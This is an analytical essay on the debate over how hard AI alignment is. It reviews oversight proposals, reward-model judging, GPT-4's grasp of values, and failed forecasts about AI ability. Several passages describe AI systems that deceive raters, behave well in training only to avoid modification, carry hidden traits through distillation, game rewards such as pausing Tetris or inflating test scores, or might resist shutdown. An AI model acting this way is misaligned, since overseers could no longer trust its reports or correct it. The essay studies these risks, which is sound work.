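Even a patient developer who watches closely has to know what to look for. This is Yudkowsky's X-and-only-X problem, which he illustrated with the Rubik's Cube program that also sends phone signals. The developer can run the program on thousands of scrambled cubes, count its moves, and train the AI on the results, but the signals never affect the score.

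The developer can add a test for phone signals only after thinking of them. The developer can show that a program solves the cube by watching it do so many times, but showing that it does nothing else requires ruling out every side effect, including those nobody has imagined. Ruling out 50 of them may teach the developer little about the next one. Yudkowsky therefore expected the careless team to be faster, because it can train on the score for X and stop there.

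Soares describes a harder puzzle of Yudkowsky's, which is to get an AI to put two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level on a plate, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry cell by cell takes extraordinary ability, so two matching strawberries would be a great capability surprise, and would also show that the developers could direct the AI at a task. But only the AI's behaviour afterwards could show whether it had the required restraint.

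The smarter overseer was half of Christiano's answer to this problem. The system might share its weights with a model trained to explain what it was doing, which would give the overseer access to the system's thinking. For the other half, developers would search for situations in which the system was likely to behave badly, or for proof that it wouldn't. He called both tasks hard and wrote that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

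Researchers have made some progress in looking inside models. Zershaaneh Qureshi describes work by the AI safety researcher Owain Evans on persona vectors, which are patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or malice. Researchers find a persona vector by comparing examples with and without the trait, and can then monitor, strengthen or weaken it. This method is a modest version of what Christiano wanted from an overseer. It doesn't fully explain how a model represents a complex idea such as evil, and researchers need examples of a trait before they can find its vector. The method would therefore miss a side effect that nobody had imagined, for the same reason that ordinary testing does.

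Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI's motives only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it will actually meet. They don't have to match human values everywhere, contrary to a central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Carlsmith's requirement is easier to satisfy than Yudkowsky's because a great many strange motives would meet it. Pessimists can reply that the most dangerous of those situations is the AI's first real chance to seize power, which developers can't rehearse realistically without giving it that chance. Carlsmith's requirement may therefore be nearly as hard to check as Yudkowsky's.

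### Feedback from people

Critics of the asymmetry answer that people can correct an AI's goals even if physical results, such as whether a bridge stands, can't, because developers choose what training rewards. If half of a model's training examples concern its behaviour, a lie reduces its reward as much as a wrong answer in algebra does. The corrections can also become more precise as the model improves. For example, a model that has learned not to lie can then learn the rare cases in which a lie is acceptable. Developers have needed far fewer examples to make a language model follow instructions than to teach it language.

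Pessimists reply that people reward the behaviour they rate highly, whether or not it is good, and that a clever enough system can raise its ratings by deceiving the raters. A system could also behave perfectly throughout training for the wrong reason. For example, a system that wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might cooperate only because developers modify systems that don't.

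Some optimists think this exaggerates the importance of the reward. A reward strengthens whatever habits of thought led to it, they say, and the system need not come to pursue the reward itself. Developers who punish the lies they catch may therefore end up with an honest system, even though a system whose only goal was to avoid being caught would be dangerous. This is a good point about how training works, but developers still have to notice when a habit has gone wrong, and they have only their own judgement and tools to do it with.

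So the disagreement is largely about how well people, or AI systems helping them, can judge. Beren Millidge is optimistic about this in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He observes that developers can often build a good reward model, the part that scores a system's output, by attaching a small, simple component to a much larger model. He compares judging with checking a proof, which is generally much easier than finding one. Young children know when things aren't going the way they want long before they can do much about it, and plenty of people criticise outcomes they could never have produced.

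Whether judging is easy enough depends on how rare good plans are. Suppose that in every million plans an AI might propose, one is excellent, and 100 are bad but would fool the judge. An AI that proposes plans at random until the judge accepts one will end up with the excellent plan about 1% of the time, because

1 / (1 + 100) ≈ 0.01

This judge is right about more than 99.98% of plans but nearly useless here. An AI that deliberately looks for plans the judge will approve could get even worse results.

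Millidge would answer that a judge can be cautious and assume that any plan it isn't sure about is bad. If this cut the rate of successful tricks from 100 in a million to one in ten million, and the judge still recognised the excellent plan, about 91% of accepted plans would be excellent. An AI that acts in the world has no equally simple policy, because it usually can't get things done by doing nothing. Millidge also acknowledges that a powerful system may find the weak points of a much smaller reward model if developers let it optimise directly against the model's scores. He also thinks nobody has settled which values to aim for.

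Millidge adds that a language model learns to understand human values with almost no extra training, because people write about them so much. Whether a system that understands those values also cares about them is a separate dispute.

### Keeping alignment one step at a time

In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano argued that developers will have a very intelligent AI before they have an extremely intelligent one, and a fairly intelligent AI before that. At each stage, the overseer would be an AI only a little less capable than the one in training, or a little more capable if amplification works. He thought pessimists tended to assume a huge gap between the overseer and the AI in training without a good reason.

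He also thought evolution was a poor guide to the difficulty, because natural selection was not aimed at keeping human goals stable. Even developers in 2018 could train a system on cases where the intended goal and other possible goals lead to different actions, or on cases where nobody seems to be watching. He wanted an AI that accepts correction. He compared this to breeding an animal for docility, which seemed to him much easier than breeding one to care about some particular complicated thing.

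It helps to put numbers on the plan. Suppose that each new system has a 1% chance of losing the intended goals, and that the chances are independent. After 50 generations, the probability that every step went well is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

If the previous system catches nine out of ten failures before anyone relies on the new one, the figure rises to 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, so good oversight at every step matters more than making any one step perfect.

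The calculation depends on the assumption that safeguards fail independently, which pessimists reject. They expect many safeguards to fail together when a system suddenly becomes much more capable. Some abilities do seem to arrive all at once. A small network might memorise its times tables one entry at a time, then learn the general method and be able to multiply numbers of almost any length. Optimists reply that developers can gradually increase the amount of unsupervised work they give a system, however suddenly it improves. That would help if both they and their competitors are patient enough to do so.

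Pope examined whether advances in capability have tended to break existing alignment techniques. He listed eight techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide the training, and eleven recent advances, such as ways of spreading training across many cheap processors. He expected no serious conflict in any of the 88 pairings. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he added that an advance in capability can also be an alignment technique. His examples of AI improving AI included Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which uses a model's own feedback to train its behaviour.

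This is a reasonable summary of the past, though Pope relied on his expectations and hadn't tested the 88 pairs. Most of the advances on his list also make training cheaper or more stable without changing the kind of system it produces. Safeguards that still work when processors become more efficient may fail when an AI has redesigned its own training.

Distillation is a more specific worry, because it is half of Christiano's loop. Developers routinely train cheaper models on the output of better ones. Qureshi reports that removing a misaligned teacher's visibly bad output before training the student may not be enough. Unwanted traits could survive in subtler patterns, stay hidden until something triggers them, or appear in one student and not in another. Distillation can evidently pass on more of a teacher's character than is visible in the text. This could also help Christiano, since a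 well-behaved teacher might pass on more than its visible good conduct. But an overseer who reads only the training data could miss failures, and the 95% in the calculation above depends on catching nearly all of them.

Byrnes suggests that optimists and pessimists about alignment are partly imagining different machines. Optimists picture an AI that really is motivated to help, and such a motive can guide it in a very wide range of situations. Pessimists ask whether the motive would survive in an AI that generated new ideas, selected the good ones and built on them indefinitely, without people supplying new training. Its concepts and options would keep changing, and so might its understanding of what helping means. When Byrnes wrote, he thought that no public model worked this way to any significant degree, so observing those models could not settle the question. He ended up mostly pessimistic.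 On his account, a long record of good behaviour under supervision should reassure people most about systems that remain under supervision.

### How current models behave

Good results from today's models are weak evidence for either camp over the other, because both expect them. Soares wrote in 2022 that AI systems would improve on various measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, and that this would create a false sense of security. Bad results are more informative, because if training in good behaviour fails to carry over to new situations, then alignment doesn't automatically come with capability.

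OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a result of this kind. Midtraining is a stage between a model's first training on general text and its later training as an assistant. At this stage, the researchers trained one version of a model on documents about aligned AI and another on documents about misaligned AI. The two versions behaved differently on tests that resembled the documents, but the difference shrank as the tests became less similar. They scored about the same on more realistic tests of chat and of work as an agent.

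This counts against the hope that a model will pick up good values just from what it reads. It also counts against the opposite fear, because training on misaligned documents didn't make the model noticeably worse on the realistic tests than training on aligned ones. The researchers described their results as preliminary and thought that other versions of midtraining might do better. OpenAI has had more encouraging results from directly rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic tasks, which is closer to the feedback that optimists rely on. The dispute is about how far values spread compared with how far a skill would spread after similar training, and neither set of results includes that comparison.

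## GPT-4's grasp of human values and the dispute over what it refuted

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. It usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions, and when users' literal words differed from what they meant, it generally did what they meant. For years, pessimists had illustrated the danger of AI with stories about machines that got this wrong. The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger should now expect alignment to be easier than they had thought. All three replied in the comments, and Barnett complained that they had all answered a claim he never made.

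### Barnett's argument

Barnett's subject is a problem that MIRI's writers called value identification or value specification. As he understands it, developers solve this problem if they can write an explicit function, *U*, that scores every possible outcome roughly as an ordinary person would. They could then connect *U* to a general-purpose planner:

chosen action = argmax over *a* of E[*U*(outcome) | *a*]

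The planner estimates how each available action *a* is likely to turn out and picks the one with the highest expected score, ignoring anything that *U* leaves out.

Barnett's argument begins with MIRI's earlier statements. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Arbital, a website that hosted many of Yudkowsky's explanations of alignment, described the complexity of value as a central difficulty for value identification. Complexity of value is the claim that what people care about doesn't reduce to anything simple, such as happiness, and takes a lot of information to describe. Barnett concludes that MIRI saw two hard problems: describing what people value, and getting an AI to pursue it.

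He then turns to GPT-4, which in his experience could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, at least from text descriptions. He was interested in betting against anyone who doubted that AI systems would soon match people at this.

Barnett considers it important that GPT-4 gives these judgements openly, because an AI could understand human values perfectly and still be useless as a *U* if it lied about them or said nothing. GPT-4 answers when asked, and Barnett thought developers would soon be able to ask one of its successors whether an outcome was good and use the reply as the score.

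His argument also assumes that an ordinary person's judgement is a high enough standard. To support this, he cites Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which describes the missing information as the judgements "you would make" and seems to place all of it in the reader's brain. If that was the standard, a system that judges as well as the reader has met it.

If these premises are right, describing human values is easier than MIRI had said. MIRI had given the difficulty of describing them as one reason to expect alignment to be hard, so its members should then be somewhat less pessimistic.

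Barnett put a notice at the top of the post saying he was not accusing MIRI of thinking AI would fail to understand human values. He also didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about those values, or that value identification was completely solved. In the comments he added that getting an AI to adopt the right goal still seemed to be the hard part of alignment, and that nobody had solved it.

### Understanding, answering and acting

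Suppose your mother is trapped in a burning building and a machine offers to get her out. The machine understands your values if it can predict that you would be horrified if it threw her out of a window. It gives you a function you can query if it truthfully answers, when asked, that throwing her out would be bad. It acts on your values if it carries her down the stairs.

| What the system does | What can still go wrong |
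|---|---|
| Understands what people value | It may lie about this or keep quiet |
| Answers questions about value truthfully | A different goal may determine what it does |
| Acts on those values | It may stop in a new situation, or once it is much more powerful |

Barnett's argument is mainly about truthful answers. Bensinger at first saw no difference between answering and understanding, since a system that understands something can presumably distinguish it from other things. When Barnett explained that a system might understand and still lie, Bensinger called the clarification helpful. But he didn't think MIRI had ever considered a truthful answering function an important part of the problem.

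GPT-4 makes the distinctions hard to apply because all it does is produce text. When someone asks it for a kind letter to a grieving friend, it writes one by predicting what a kind letter would contain. One commenter concluded that predicting people's preferences and fulfilling them were nearly the same thing in such a system. That seems right for letters, but it is less clear for a system that makes long plans of its own, which could predict accurately what people want and use that prediction to keep them from interfering.

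### What the older texts support

The burning building example comes from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump that makes specified outcomes happen. You ask it to increase the distance between your mother and the centre of the building, and it throws her out. He then lists what the wish omitted, such as that you wanted her alive and unburned. The full description of what you wanted is finite but large.

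This supports Barnett's view that the amount of information was part of the problem. But the essay also states that a genie can grant wishes safely only if it shares the wisher's values, which fits MIRI's account. Bensinger acknowledged that the Outcome Pump is bad at understanding language, but said the argument didn't depend on this. Even if the device could hold a good conversation, he argued, someone would still have to get the right content into its goals.

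Soares's 2017 talk is better evidence for Barnett. Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

The planner above shows why. Let *U* be 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, and suppose the broom assigns a 99% probability to the cauldron being full. If it stops, its expected score is 0.99. If another bucket would raise that probability to 99.9%, pouring has an expected score of 0.999, so it pours. Flooding the floor doesn't lower its score, because *U* depends only on whether the cauldron is full. Mickey could add a penalty for wet floors, but the broom would still ignore anything else he forgot to include.

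Soares said that most of the critical work was designing a good process for learning values and making sure the planner was correctly connected to the result. He named both of Barnett's problems and did not suggest that the first was easy. Bensinger replied that the broom was never meant to be bad at English. He took the lesson to be that even a small task is hard to express as something a machine can safely maximise. His reading of the arithmetic is fair, but with it he also concedes that writing down the goal was one of the difficulties.

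Barnett pointed out that the AI in Bensinger's essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* cares a great deal about the function its programmers wrote, and maximises it exactly, but doesn't care what they meant. Pessimists often use the essay's title as a slogan, and people take it to mean that an AI will know what they asked for and disobey. Bensinger mostly accepted Barnett's reading. He had written the essay before he worked at MIRI, and he no longer found it plausible that anyone could give an advanced AI a goal written out by hand.

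The strongest text supporting Barnett is another Arbital page. It describes an ideal function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value to people, and says that for a superintelligence this "probably solves the whole problem". That is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's statement that MIRI never considered such a function important. However, the function must return the true value "in all its glory", which is much more than an ordinary person's opinion.

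MIRI's technical papers are the best evidence for its own account. In the abstract of his paper on value learning, Soares warns that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily follow them. MIRI makes the same point in its research agenda, using the evolutionary example of contraception. But MIRI also says there that it's implausible anyone could write out the operators' full intentions, even for simple tasks. It proposes that machines learn those intentions from data, much as they learn to recognise cats. GPT-4 did roughly that, though by a method MIRI hadn't predicted.

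MIRI had been saying for years that understanding human values isn't enough, and had also treated describing them as a real problem. Barnett's history is largely right, but it doesn't follow that MIRI ever thought a good description would remove most of the danger.

### Yudkowsky's and Soares's replies

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, getting something into an AI's preferences is harder than getting it into the AI's predictions, which is straightforward in principle. The complexity of human values matters for the harder task. An unreliable method might be good enough to put a single yes-or-no fact into an AI's goals, but human values contain a great many such facts, so the method has many more ways to fail.

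He compared GPT-4's understanding to the ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need good bearings, but better bearings are no reason to expect that anyone will build one. The comparison assumes what is in dispute, because physics rules out perpetual motion and nobody has shown that anything rules out giving an AI good goals.

Barnett accepted another commenter's summary of his side, that a program no longer has to contain a description of human values because it can instead contain a short instruction to call GPT and ask what is good. One reply was that a program could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers. Bensinger also asked what developers gain by consulting an AI when they could already consult a person.

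One answer, which Bensinger himself suggested might count, is practical. If a training run needs a million judgements and a person takes a minute over each, the work takes about 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time employment. A model can do it in far less time, so it can supply human-level judgement where people could not have, although the judgement itself is no better.

A more technical comment explains why a model's understanding might not help. Training tends to favour goals that are simple to specify, and a system that already has a concept can specify a goal involving that concept in a few bits. But this applies to bad goals too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "do what people value" falls from a million bits to 30 once the system understands people, while "do what the raters will approve" falls from 10,000 bits to 20. Both goals have become much easier to specify. If each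 extra bit halves a goal's chances, the raters' approval is still favoured by

2^(30 − 20) = 1,024 to 1

The real numbers are unknown. According to the commenter, the main arguments for expecting deceptive AI hold that goals matching human values have a disadvantage of this kind. The commenter was less sure whether a goal of pure prediction is simpler to specify than a deceptive one. Barnett's evidence shows that the good goal has become easier to specify, but the outcome depends on how easy it is to specify compared with the alternatives.

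Soares found Barnett's argument hard to understand. His best restatement was that values had proved easier to extract from human data than he had expected, which would make it easier to solve the part of alignment that concerns what to aim for, less than 20% of the problem. Barnett said this was close. Soares still disagreed, because he thought the hard part of choosing what to aim for was finding concepts that remain good when something powerful optimises for them, and that answering ethical dilemmas well doesn't reveal such concepts.

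When Barnett pressed him for a prediction, Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1991 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. The test was whether it would invent an indirect answer, such as telling the machines to work out what people would want after much more thought. He didn't expect the next models to do this. He admitted that the test was only loosely related to the ability in question, which makes it a poor way to settle the argument.

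Soares also said he usually introduced the subject with the fragility of human values because that was the easiest step to follow. He thought the answer to that difficulty was probably to describe the values indirectly, and that most of the problem lay in pointing an AI at anything at all. This may explain much of the dispute, since readers remembered the introductory examples better than the rest of the theory, which the people who wrote them still had in mind.

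### Two meanings of "human values"

One commenter who had read the whole thread thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most of the commenters meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do, which GPT-4 can report. MIRI's writers meant something closer to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. To find that, a system would have to come up with new moral ideas, which the commenter thought was about as hard as making scientific discoveries and far beyond GPT-4.

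This explains some of the confusion, but MIRI's case doesn't depend on the higher standard. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that he wasn't asking for perfect goals, and that current techniques couldn't produce even an AI that reliably refrained from killing everyone. Bensinger said he would be satisfied with an AI that built the technology for copying human brains into computers and then shut itself down, which wouldn't require it to solve any deep question of moral philosophy.

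Barnett made good use of Arbital's earlier advice to developers, which was to start with an AI that performs limited tasks. Arbital called it "still difficult" even to explain to such an AI that it should "cure cancer" without killing patients. GPT-4 usually grasps unstated conditions like that one, which counts as progress on tasks of this kind by MIRI's own standard.

### Davis's dialogue

In Zack M. Davis's play *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), the optimist Simplicia shows the pessimist Doomimir a conversation in which GPT-4 agrees to let its user shut it down and adjust its goals. Doomimir dismisses this as role-play, since the model would claim to be a cat if instructed to. He asks Simplicia to imagine an intelligent alien who has been captured and forced to act in a play. The alien could learn her lines perfectly, but her performance as an obedient character would not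 show whether she was planning to escape.

Simplicia's best reply is that the alien had goals of her own before anyone captured her, whereas a language model has no such history and learned to reason by absorbing how people reason. She mentions SayCan, a system that turns "I spilled something; can you help?" into steps for a robot, such as finding a sponge and bringing it over. The steps are sensible because the model learned from people who clean up spills, rather than searching through every possible way to make a spill disappear.

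Doomimir also objects to Barnett's proposal, saying that a planner clever enough to fool the people who grade its plans will learn to fool a language model that grades them. Simplicia asks whether anyone needs such a planner when a large number of actresses who stay in character could do so much. Doomimir replies that people would then have handed their future to something whose idea of obedience may differ from theirs.

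Simplicia and Doomimir disagree less than they seem to. Simplicia accepts that obedience will probably break down somewhere on the way to a superintelligence, and she wants to know where, and for what kinds of system. Doomimir thinks it is unwise to run a system that would turn on people if it were stronger, and to hope that it isn't strong enough yet. Researchers can study Simplicia's question by experiment, and Doomimir doesn't answer it in the dialogue.

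In the comments on *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, one reader thought Simplicia had conceded too much. He saw no evidence of an actress inside GPT-4, or that models had become more like one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The extra intelligence seemed to go directly into predicting text. This was a good point in 2023, but it is a weaker defence of today's models because developers now train them to pursue tasks for hours as agents. Still, a model can pursue an assigned task without having a hidden goal.

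Another reader objected that GPT-4 had only talked about being shut down. Someone who wanted to stop it would press a button without asking, so the conversation is weak evidence of what it would do. In reply, someone suggested that a better test would be to give the model a command named "shutdown", tell it that the command permanently deletes the model, order it to shut itself down, and see whether it uses the command. Unlike Simplicia's example, this tests what the model does and not just what it says, though it still can't show what a much more capable model would do.

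### The literal genie and reinforcement learning

A year after his post, Barnett restated his point, relying less heavily on MIRI's texts. He wrote that around 2015, people who worried about AI commonly imagined a system that pursues its given goal to a literal extreme. Language models instead usually follow instructions roughly as the user intended.

Steven Byrnes agrees about the language models he had seen, but expects the literal genie to return. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that language models behave in human ways because they get most of their ability from imitating human text. He illustrates this with a guess at a model's chances of writing a difficult proof. They might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after it has learned to predict text, 1% after training on ratings and 30% after training on problems with checkable answers. Counted in doublings, prediction contributes

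log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156

and everything afterwards contributes about eight. On these numbers, about 95% of the improvement comes from imitation, and human habits come with it.

Reinforcement learning that builds behaviour from scratch has no such advantage. The system learns whatever raises its reward, which a programmer has to write in code. Byrnes recalls a program that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. An AI that learned everything this way could know exactly what its programmers meant but have no motivation to do it.

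He also doubts that good behaviour in a language model proves as much as it seems to. To illustrate his reasoning with invented percentages, suppose that 50% of a model's responses come from niceness that will last, 5% come from niceness that will end when an opportunity arises, and 45% are incoherent or bad-tempered. Raters can remove the last group but can't tell the other two apart, so those two end up at about 91% and 9% of responses, still a ratio of ten to one. Training that rewards success by any means could then shift the ratio toward the niceness that won't last.

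If Byrnes is right, GPT-4's good behaviour is evidence about systems that get their abilities the way GPT-4 did. He thought concern should grow if models came to rely more on reinforcement learning, and reasoning models already do. Fable 5's reruns in Epoch AI's test fit his worry, since the model knew that they served only to get a good score. But inflating results is very different from wanting to escape developers' control.

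### Which premises GPT-4 damaged

GPT-4 most weakened the premise that machines would learn to understand English only just before they became uncontrollable. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised a commenter's line that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". With so little time between the two, nobody could have used machines' understanding of English to make them safer. Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to reach GPT-3's or GPT-4's level of language ability before it could match people in general science, and that this had changed some of their models of AI. Developers now have years to give instructions in plain language, use models to judge other models, and read what a system writes while it works on a problem.

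GPT-4 also weakened the premise that extracting ordinary moral judgement from human data would take special work, since that judgement came largely as a by-product of learning to predict text. One reviewer of Barnett's post wrote that "we", meaning MIRI's staff and the wider community around it, had once thought it impossible to extract even approximate human values safely, but had since changed their minds.

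GPT-4's grasp of ethics doesn't refute the premise that a system can know what people value without caring about it, because that premise never implied that GPT-4 would be bad at ethics. But the premise means only that caring doesn't follow automatically from knowing, which is no reason to think that developers will fail when they deliberately train a model to act on what it knows. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett goes further than he did in his post. He accepts that GPT-4's ethics could be fake, but finds it more plausible that its alignment generalises well, as a person's might. Pessimists who say that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences are also making a claim about its inner workings, and they had little direct evidence for it.

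Another premise is that an approximately correct description of human values will fail once a powerful planner optimises for it. GPT-4 doesn't test this premise, because it answers questions and follows instructions without searching for the highest-scoring future. Its good answers about cauldrons don't show what would happen if its judgement became the *U* in Barnett's formula.

Whether alignment as a whole has become easier is a more important question than who said what in 2008, and Barnett agrees that current arguments matter far more than old ones. When Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant in the thread, pressed him for a concrete plan, Barnett proposed using a model's judgements as the reward for training a more independent AI. He gave the general strategy a better than even chance of working if developers could also make the AI adopt the intended goal. Kokotajlo replied that this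 condition sounded like "basically the whole alignment problem".

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on that condition in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that modern machine learning doesn't let people choose a superintelligence's goals, and that the goals it ends up with are "vanishingly unlikely" to match human values. This argument doesn't require an AI that takes instructions too literally, like a genie, because the problem arises before anyone gives it instructions. *IABIED Book Review* likewise describes them as expecting an AI with strange, alien values.

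GPT-4's moral answers can't refute this version directly, but they don't support it either. A reviewer for Lawfare thought the book had left open how hard alignment is. Barnett has since written a critique of the book with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists the critique under the title *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. That title is too strong if it means that no evidence could count against the book. The book's claim is about what training does to a system's goals, and researchers can investigate that by watching what models do when acting on human values would reduce their reward.

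## Forecasts about AI ability that failed, and which premise failed in each

Critics can call the pessimists' case unfalsifiable because it is mostly about systems that nobody has built. Forecasts about what AI will soon be able to do are easier to check, and many have failed. Some came from people who expect AI to kill everyone, and others from people who find that idea ridiculous. The wrong assumption behind each failed forecast matters because the forecaster's other claims often depend on it too.

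### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought that language models had a mathematical flaw. "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed," LeCun (2024) wrote on a slide for a talk at Harvard. An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. LeCun supposed that every token has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

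P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about one time in 23,000. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He also wrote on his slide that such models can't be made factual or non-toxic and aren't controllable, so his claim was about alignment as well as capability.

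Reasoning models still write one token at a time, and they do better when they write more. If the error rate *e* were 1% per token, a 5,000-token attempt would be right less than once in 10²¹ tries. DeepSeek's model solved 71% of its competition problems with attempts that ran to thousands of words. The formula can't show that such models are doomed if its defenders can choose a lower *e* to fit any success rate. For example, an error rate of about one in 15,000 would give 71% over 5,000 tokens.

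*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. The last assumption did the most damage. Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, but that a model which has gone wrong has a 10% chance at each later step of noticing and repairing the mistake. In the long run, the model is on track for

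0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

of its steps, whether it writes a thousand of them or a million. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* made this objection in words, pointing out that a model can write down a wrong answer while thinking and then correct it. DeepSeek's model learned to recheck its steps during training.

The assumption of a constant error rate is doubtful too. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a few key tokens. If ten tokens in a thousand-token answer each carry a 1% risk of error and the rest are safe, the whole answer is correct about 90% of the time.

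LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). He still said again at a seminar in September 2025 that the models were doomed, as PPC Land reports in *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Other researchers still use versions of the argument, but they state its conditions. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) formalises it for tasks with a single correct response, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens can't undo an earlier error. Those conditions suit some tasks. For example, an agent that has sent a payment to the wrong account can't reverse it by thinking again, so the formula may describe long chains of irreversible actions better than it describes mathematics.

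### Learning from text alone

In a 2020 paper, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages without seeing anything on land. It then cuts the cable and poses as one of them. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, whose replies were useless.

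Later models can answer requests like this. The robot system SayCan, for example, used a language model that had learned, from text, that a sponge is useful for cleaning up a spill. A book excerpt in Fortune (2026) describes how language models start with nothing like a dictionary and develop their own way of representing what words mean, without anyone building it in.

The failed premise was that nobody can learn how objects behave by reading about them. The octopus could learn from only two people's messages, whereas a language model is trained on millions of people's accounts of sticks, ropes, wounds and animals. The model predicts the next word better if it tracks how those things behave.

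Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn meaning from text combined with other data, such as the results of running code. Developers now train models on images, ratings and test results, so today's agents differ from the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, which had only text. This defence is weaker for SayCan's language model, which had learned from text. Another defence is that Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between language and what speakers intend to communicate, which lies outside the text. If meaning requires access to something outside the text by definition, no answer about bears could refute them, but then that part of their argument isn't a forecast about ability.

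### Solutions that were not in the training data

People who are sceptical about language models can still be pessimistic about AI. Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, predicted that "none of the currently known avenues of capability advancement are sufficient" for artificial general intelligence. He expected someone to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and expected that, by default, everyone would die within a year of that.

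He thought language models could solve only scattered problems, those "the solutions to which are present in their training data" and close variations on them. In his view, people overestimated the models because they didn't know what the data contained. He also expected reinforcement learning to help little outside subjects where answers are easy to check. He thought letting models think for millions of tokens might lead to "math being solved", but he didn't expect it to. He expected reports of AI discoveries to turn out to be "misleading or cherry-picked".

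Within 18 months, OpenAI's agents had proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down, and another of its models had made progress on 372 open problems. The models can't have copied these results from their training data, because nobody had found them before. Ruthenis's view that AI is competent only at isolated points was therefore wrong, at least for mathematics. But he overestimated AI on an easier test. He mostly expected it to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2025, when the best score was only 40%.

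His doubts about subjects where answers are hard to check have held up better. Agents failed to invent a training method for Epoch AI, which fits his account, though models have improved at ordinary office work. He wrote that if AI solved mathematics, "it might invalidate the rest of my predictions". AI hasn't solved all of mathematics, but it has come close enough that his other predictions need new support.

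Ruthenis and his commenters also disagreed about how technology improves. He argued that nobody invented the aeroplane by making small changes to carriages, so small changes to language models wouldn't produce general intelligence. One commenter cited a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people cut the training time to a fifteenth of what it had been through 21 separate innovations, none of them a new approach to AI.

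### The Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that events would settle before any catastrophe. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gives an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky, the pessimist about alignment, had said "at least 16%". Christiano later treated that forecast as exactly 16%, twice his own.

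Christiano had looked up old problems and the scores needed for medals. He thought machines could already do most of the geometry and some of the algebra by mechanical methods, but would struggle with the hardest problems, which each require a new idea. He therefore thought an AI might win gold in a year when enough of the problems suited it. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and a roughly 20% chance that one would win only bronze or silver.

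AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's system scored 35 out of 42 in July 2025, enough for gold. OpenAI also reached the gold standard and, in a statement quoted on Redwood Research's blog, described its system as "an LLM doing math and not a specific formal math system". Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won.

The premise that failed was that machines would depend on problems suited to mechanical methods. General language models wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. But a score of 35 means five complete solutions, and both systems failed to solve problem six, the hardest under Christiano's rule. The result therefore did not contradict his 4% forecast. He had said in advance that a gold medal without the hardest problem would change his mind less.

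Neither man had actually predicted the result, since both thought it more likely than not that AI would fail. Christiano gave Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, meaning that Yudkowsky had assigned the result twice the probability. If no AI had won, Christiano would have earned only

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13

bits, because both had expected that outcome.

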